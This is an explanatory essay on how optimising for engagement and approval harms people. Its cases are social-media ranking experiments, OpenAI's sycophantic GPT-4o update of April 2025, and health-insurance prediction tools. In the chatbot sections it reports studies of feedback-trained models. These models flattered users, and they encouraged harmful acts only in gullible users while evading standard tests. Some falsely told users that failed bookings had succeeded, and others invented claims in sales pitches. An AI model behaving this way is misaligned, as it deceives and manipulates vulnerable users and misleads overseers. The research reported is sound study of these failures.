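*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the Washington Post's report on the same documents, made the angry emoji the best-known detail of the affair. Facebook cut the emoji's weight from 5 to 1.5 and then, around October 2020, planned to cut it to zero. Metz quotes an internal proposal by employees who had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. The emoji probably mattered less than its fame suggests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight on emoji reactions promoted far more affection than anger. Significant comments earned six times as many points as any emoji, and angry comments earned as much as kind ones.

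The business benefit also faded. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits. In India this optimisation had been reducing daily use on Android phones since at least April 2018, and Facebook compensated by showing more video. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

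### Impulse and considered choice

Facebook's planners treated a comment as a sign that someone cared about the exchange. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. The platform in its model tries to maximise users' utility but observes only what they do, and they often choose things in the moment that they don't want on reflection.

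A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Someone opens an app for news of friends, which is worth 5 to them. They then view another post on impulse with probability p, and after each extra post they view one more with the same probability. Each extra post wastes time worth 1. On average, they view p/(1 − p) extra posts per visit.

| p | Extra posts per visit | Net value to the user |
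|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 |

When the company raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, extra viewing quadruples and the visit loses three quarters of its value to the user. At 0.9 the user would be better off without the app and, in a calm moment, deletes it. Until then, the company's logs record only rising engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces both long sessions that people get little from and engagement that climbs steadily until users abruptly quit. The example assumes that the user judges p correctly. Someone who underestimates it may keep using the app even though it leaves them worse off.

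People would also stay longer if the company found more posts they would deliberately choose to read, and in that case they would be better off. In the model, whether welfare rises with engagement depends on how the content changes, so a company that looks only at time spent can't tell a better feed from a more compulsive one.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) extends the argument from one user to a whole platform. Lerman uses "functional misalignment" to mean a mismatch between a system's skill at predicting behaviour and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve, and attributes it to three causes. First, quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements, so models learn them more easily. Second, retraining on users' responses amplifies small early differences. Third, the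 effects combine across millions of people to produce outcomes nobody chose, such as hostility between groups or a false idea of what most people think.

Lerman's clearest evidence for the second cause is an older experiment called MusicLab, in which people listened to unknown artists' songs, which were ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, different songs became the most popular in identical settings, and a control group's judgement of quality predicted popularity poorly. The experiment had no personalisation, so the loop can distort results by itself. The first cause is harder to establish because it requires evidence of what people want when they stop to think.

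### Asking users about their own feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

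Tweets in Twitter's ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. Readers valued the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued the political ones 0.18 less, so for politics the ranking served their stated wishes worse than chronological order did.

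Ranking by what people say they want can reduce how much they see from their political opponents. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and attacks on those opponents stayed about as common. The pool was very small, so a platform with more posts to choose from might be able to find civil ones from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without giving people more content from their own side.

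*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's broader values. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from accounts people chose to follow reflected their values, while the posts that X amplified tended to go against them. Replies seem to be the main reason. People often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the ranking appeared to give replies a lot of weight, even though they made up just 6.8% of interactions.

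The study was observational, so it can't prove this, but 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) includes a response from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who largely agreed. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the biggest source of "ragebait", and that X had since made it count 15 times as much for a friend's post. He said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, which would mean that one weight had caused much of it.

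### Experiments that changed the feed

Researchers have to change a feed for a random subset of users to find out how it affects people, because an audit only shows what the feed contains.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a feed-ranking experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or hostility to the other party, and flagged posts with at least four. Participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the extension either moved flagged posts down or inserted more of them, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

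People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with three years or more of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The 95% confidence interval for the warming was 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be much smaller. Participants also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling if they saw fewer flagged posts, and about 5 points more if they saw more, but a survey after the experiment found no difference in their emotions.

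The change's effect on a platform's engagement is less clear. The 2024 preprint reports no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the version published in the journal *Science* in 2025 found that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

In an earlier and larger project, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Milli and colleagues note that the measurements were taken between two weeks and three months after the experiment started. Related experiments on Meta's platforms, which removed reshares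 or demoted like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either.

Ranking could still influence political views if switching it off doesn't undo its earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues tested this possibility in summer 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 3,760 who already used the ranked feed, turning it off changed no political attitude, much as in the Meta study. Among the 1,200 or so who had been using the chronological feed, turning ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

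The X study's proposed explanation is that people begin to follow accounts the ranked feed shows them. On X, these accounts disproportionately belonged to conservative activists, whose posts stay in the feed after ranking is turned off. This is a good reason to interpret the Meta result cautiously, though it doesn't prove that the same thing happened on Facebook. People who had chosen X's chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture. Like the Meta study, the X study found no effect on dislike of the other party.

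The longest test ran for six months around the 2024 election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants. One ranking moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from 95 outlets. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X.

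On average, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under the changed rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. This was mainly because of the ranking that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant harm to people's experience. These effects are small, but a platform could apply such a change to all its users and keep it in place.

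### The case for ranking by engagement

People may regret an evening of scrolling and still prefer a ranked feed to the alternatives. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", in which a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking nearly universal. The employee's reasons were that people like ranked feeds more than chronological ones and that use drops at once when the company turns ranking off. Economists would say that users reveal their preferences by what they do. Surveys can also mislead, because people may describe the tastes they wish they had.

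This is a serious argument, and the small overall preference for ranked tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit supports it a little. But Kleinberg and colleagues' model would also predict a drop in use if ranking worked mainly by appealing to impulse, and usage figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The employee also saw drawbacks to ranking. When a feed hides dull posts, adding a friend has almost no downside, so people collect contacts they hardly care about and share fewer personal things.

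A second defence is that safety is profitable. The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told a jury in 2026 that protecting children also protects Meta's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. In that case, Tennessee accuses Meta of concealing harm to young people's mental health. But Arturo Béjar, who worked on safety at Meta for eight years, claimed in a federal trial that August that the company almost always chose users and revenue over safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta denies the states' allegations.

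Each may be right about some changes. The extra time users spent on X in Stray and colleagues' experiment suggests that some improvements don't hurt a platform's business, and a company has its own reasons to make those. Zuckerberg's condition for the reshare change concerned improvements that would reduce engagement, where the profit motive works against safety.

The evidence on young people's mental health is disputed. Lerman cites meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that link heavier use of digital platforms with poorer mental health, but accepts that researchers still debate whether one causes the other. Unhappiness may instead lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones. Lerman proposes that seeing idealised bodies provokes envy, which holds users' attention, so the system shows them more of the same. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above tests it. Gauthier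 and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both found no significant effect on well-being, but Gauthier's participants were about 50 on average and Stray's were all adults. Both studies also compared one feed with another, so they provide little evidence about the effect of using social media at all.

### Harms outside the experiments

The experiments mainly measured effects on viewers, such as anger, warmth towards opponents, political opinions and time spent. They could not measure the kind of change in political writing that the Polish party described to Facebook's own researchers, because changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives politicians and publishers no reason to write differently. Both the treated and control groups saw posts that people had written to suit the existing ranking. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform changed its ranking and writers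 adjusted. That seems likely, but nobody outside the companies can test it.

The designs also left out other people, such as the subjects of false rumours. Milli and colleagues collected no advertisements, so their audit did not cover any money that users lost to scam advertisements. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones.

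Rare but severe harm is the hardest to detect. As an illustration, if ranking seriously harmed one user in 10,000 each year, it would harm about 300,000 people on Facebook, which had nearly three billion users in 2021. In a six-month experiment with 9,386 participants, the expected number of people harmed would be less than one.

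## Chatbots trained on user approval and sales

Training a chatbot on some users' reactions changes how it talks to everyone, because it writes its own replies rather than choosing among existing posts as a social media feed does. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training and released a version that flattered people and fuelled their anger. The company withdrew the update within days.

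### How several scores become one

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next. The model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things.

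Someone has to decide how much each signal counts, as Facebook's team did with likes and comments. OpenAI has not disclosed its weights, but a simple sum with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is ready for investors. A frank reply says the plan leaves out rent, and a flattering one calls it brilliant. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the company's primary signal, and the flattering one scores 0.5. The company is considering adding a thumbs-up score (0.5 for the frank reply, 0.9 for the flattering one) and a warmth score (0.4 and 0.8), each with a weight of one half.

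| Signals in the reward | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary and thumbs | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Primary and warmth | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 1.25 | 1.35 |

A team that tested each addition separately would see the frank reply win both times and would approve both additions. With both in place, training favours flattery because the primary signal, though its weight is unchanged, now makes up only half of the total.

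### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's explanation of its own failure is similar. The company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, every few months, often by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update included changes to how training used feedback from users, memory (what the chatbot retains about a person from earlier chats) and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial, including one that added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

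Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have been a direct test.

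Before the launch, OpenAI staff ran the usual checks. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time and were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but no launch evaluation tracked either. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable test results and the concerns of a few testers, and it decided to launch.

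The A/B test was a weak check for this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and usage. Training had just begun to use the ratings as a reward, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on the test.

The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

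On 2 May OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and give hands-on testing more weight.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.
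- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

It also admitted that it had not focused on how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, for the New York Times report *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The rise in return visits helped a harmful update get released, whereas in Zinkevich's story about Alice, a fall in daily users stopped a launch.

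The reporters also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for less than a week, so it can't explain all of these cases. A count like this also can't establish how often ChatGPT causes a crisis.

### What agreeable answers do to people

Thumbs-up ratings might still be a good guide if people liked agreeable answers because those answers helped them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this for advice about personal conflicts.

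The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. On average, the models did so about 50% more often than people. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Reddit voters can be mistaken about right and wrong, but when the models took a clear position on statements about harmful acts, including deception and self-harm, they endorsed 47% of them.

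In one experiment, 804 participants read about a hypothetical conflict and then saw an AI response that either supported the person in the wrong or disagreed with them. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

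After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version were 1.04 points surer on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects in the hypothetical experiment were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. Yet in both experiments participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on ratings or return visits would therefore reinforce the responses that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

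The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may help explain the effect. In the live experiment, which was more realistic, the harm was modest, and it was measured by what people said they would do after one conversation about a fairly minor quarrel. That experiment compared two chatbots, so it can't show whether the sycophantic one did more harm than a loyal friend would have.

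Evidence about longer use is weaker. Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was correlated with worse outcomes but, as with social media, this doesn't show that the use caused them. The research also covered chatbot use in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of flattery.

Some people want a warm and agreeable chatbot and may have good reasons. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, devoted users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the old model every day. A company needs a better reason than its own taste to override this preference. Cheng and colleagues' results provide one, because the chatbot's answers also affect the person who is owed an apology, and that person doesn't rate the conversation.

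### Manipulating the few who reward it

An average rating can hide a small group of users whom the chatbot treats much worse than the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published five months before OpenAI's update. They trained small language models only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, received ratings and learned to produce more of what the users liked. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

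The main model had already gone through safety training and at first rarely behaved badly. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted approval for taking drugs or committing violence. It also learned to tell users that failed travel bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened.

At this point every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations, where many people would value an unwelcome truth, so the researchers made most users reward sound advice and only a few reward harmful encouragement. Each user had a short background description. In the second group, it hinted that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when that group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could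 also learn to do this from other cues, with no hint of gullibility.

This manipulation would be hard to detect from overall ratings. In a hypothetical example, if it raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 20% to 90% among 2% of users and changed nothing for the rest, the overall share would rise by 1.4 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead of lying about failed bookings. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

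Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change in the trained models. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. The added safety examples improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour remained. Reading the model's reasoning would have helped little more, because when the researchers had the model write it out before answering, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

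The experiments had no real users, so they can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something dangerous. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings alongside other signals, which should have limited the ratings' effect. But the results show that even a very small group of vulnerable users can affect what a model learns, if the model can recognise them. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has a lot of information that could identify such users.

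### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Companies can also train a model directly on commercial success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this for product pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts about the news. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and told the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages based on a real description, biography or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different life histories, who commented on the messages and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular message and trains the model to write more like the one that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's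 comments, so it can learn which parts of a pitch worked.

The researchers trained on 1,024 items for each task and tested on another 1,024. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages, before and after | Other harm, before and after |
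|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% | |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | Populist rhetoric: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% | Populist rhetoric: 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.6%, 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.0%, 1.4% |

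Nine of the ten measures of harm rose, while false content in Llama's social media posts became less common. Many of the made-up details were small and plausible. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article had said at least 78. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check these details.

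The paper's summary pairs its best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The "sales" are choices between two pitches, and the 14% rise is a change from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. When El and Zou trained Qwen by rejection fine-tuning, its misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 15, while its win rate barely changed.

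Counting populist rhetoric as a harm is also debatable. El and Zou accept that it can reflect real public feeling, but they object to a model adopting it only because it wins approval.

El and Zou checked one result with people, who compared product descriptions from Llama before and after text feedback and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is very close to the simulated result and is good evidence that the trained pitches were more persuasive, but the participants did not buy anything. A real customer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims in this way. Their simulation included no later consequences, and they did not repeat the human check for elections or social media.

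The harms also depended on who was in the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. The models became at least as persuasive as before, and misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased. But on average, false content in election messages did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The findings on sales pitches and populism are therefore better supported than the others.

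At least one developer, OpenAI, restricts this kind of training for elections. It rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train one of its models on election content through its service. They found no similar restriction for sales or social media.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separate but coordinated suits using the same lawyers. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

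The states use sycophancy mainly as evidence of motive. They argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent. Florida's complaint, filed in June, states the business reasoning more explicitly. According to ArcaMax, it alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations by agreeing with users, because longer conversations produce more data and more purchases. Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that a coalition of 42 states also demanded OpenAI's records on user engagement and sycophancy that month.

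OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it added that no system can be perfect and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards. But a week before the states sued, the child safety group Common Sense Media called the product an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

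These are allegations, and the April 2025 update partly supports each side. Return visits seem to have influenced the decision to launch, which fits the states' argument. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, even though its test users had liked it.

The two sides also disagree about how much harm is acceptable. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to choose. Bird said the attorneys general refused to accept that. Altman's argument is easier to defend for adults who understand the risks than for children or people whom a user hurts.

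### Testing for sycophancy before a launch

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, describes a growing effort at the company to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. This aim doesn't establish how much sycophancy would stop a release.

Cheng and colleagues' method would make a reasonable basic test. A developer could give each new model the same quarrels, count how often it sides with a person who is clearly in the wrong, and refuse to launch it if the count rises. This would probably have caught a change as broad as the one in April 2025, but it would be much less likely to catch the behaviour Williams and colleagues produced, because their models treated most users well.

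A developer could look for this by asking the same question on behalf of users with different histories and comparing the answers. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting suspicious responses to the kinds of conversation used in training, where a model is most likely to repeat what it has learned. Outside groups such as Common Sense Media can compare answers across users, but only the developer has the conversations needed for the inspection.

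## Choosing the wrong quantity to predict

Feeds and chatbots learn from what users do and like, but hospitals, insurers and public agencies more often train models on outcomes in their own records, such as bills, arrests or days in a nursing home. A model can predict a target label like this accurately and still do harm if the label differs systematically from the quantity that matters for the decision. Random errors in a label tend to cancel out over thousands of cases, but a systematic error affects the same kinds of people every time, and more of the same data doesn't remove it.

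### Medical cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used tool. Unusually for outsiders, they had access to its inputs, scores and objective. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

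The tool used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have approved the tool. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

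This happened because the hospital's Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than its White patients but cost only 12% more. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had lower bills for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher bills for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations. Poorer patients may have no transport to a clinic or may be unable to leave work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. The researchers cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The study doesn't establish how much each cause contributes, but any of them would make cost understate illness.

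### Two equally ill patients

Suppose a programme has two places and three candidates, and a model predicts next year's cost as

0.8 × last year's cost + $1,000 × number of chronic conditions

Ana and Ben are equally ill. Ana sees specialists regularly, while Ben has no car and loses pay when he goes to the doctor. Carl is healthier than both. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chronic conditions | Cost last year | Predicted cost next year |
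|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | $12,000 | $13,600 |
| Ben | 4 | $7,000 | $9,600 |
| Carl | 3 | $11,500 | $12,200 |

The places go to Ana and Carl. Suppose all three predictions turn out exactly right. Ben's is right because he still has no car next year and again gets less care than he needs. The model has no errors left to correct, so improving its accuracy can't help him. Ranking the candidates by illness would give the places to Ana and Ben.

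The model doesn't know anyone's race. If Black patients are more often in Ben's position, it will still put them at a disadvantage.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues first used a simulation to estimate the size of the problem. They took the patients above the 97th percentile and repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient with a sicker Black patient from below that threshold, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

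This often-quoted figure is not a prediction of what a better model would do. The swaps relied on illness counts from the year the tool was predicting, which no model would have in advance. They also skipped sick White patients below the cutoff.

The researchers next tested something closer to what a developer could build. They trained three models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

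| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which may matter to whoever pays for the programme.

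The manufacturer had reasons to choose cost, since saving money was one of the programme's aims and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a sensible label even for a hospital that cared only about its budget.

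When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Everything else about the model, including its inputs, stayed the same.

The 84% comes from a test on existing records, so it doesn't measure what happened to patients. It also counts chronic conditions, which the new label was partly designed to predict. A condition usually enters a patient's record only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. The new label therefore probably still has some of the old fault.

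The researchers and the manufacturer planned to build the change into a later version. News reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) later included Optum among the developers in its eight case studies, which cover only systems still in use.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Another UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, built a tool called nH Predict for patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth used it for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance. The tool compares a new patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the person should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

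If the estimate is based on how long earlier patients stayed, it has a weakness like that of the cost label, because the length of a stay depends partly on how much care an insurer agreed to cover. A patient who went home early because coverage ended would count as someone who needed few days. An insurer has little reason to correct this error, because shorter estimates save it money.

The families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company used nH Predict to cut off care that patients' doctors considered necessary. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

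Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. Employees who missed it risked discipline. On a projection of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, a shorter stay could offset a longer one. Either way, the prediction had become a goal for staff, and if they adjusted stays to match it, the tool would look accurate.

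The best-known allegation about nH Predict, that it has a "90% error rate", is a good reason to investigate the tool but doesn't measure its accuracy. According to the complaint, patients who appealed a denial won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800 denials. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%. Reversals are also common across Medicare Advantage, where insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

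UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict guides families and care providers but does not make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. Its formal answer to the suit raised 23 defences, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). They include arguments that federal law overrides the claims and that patients should have gone through the appeals process first.

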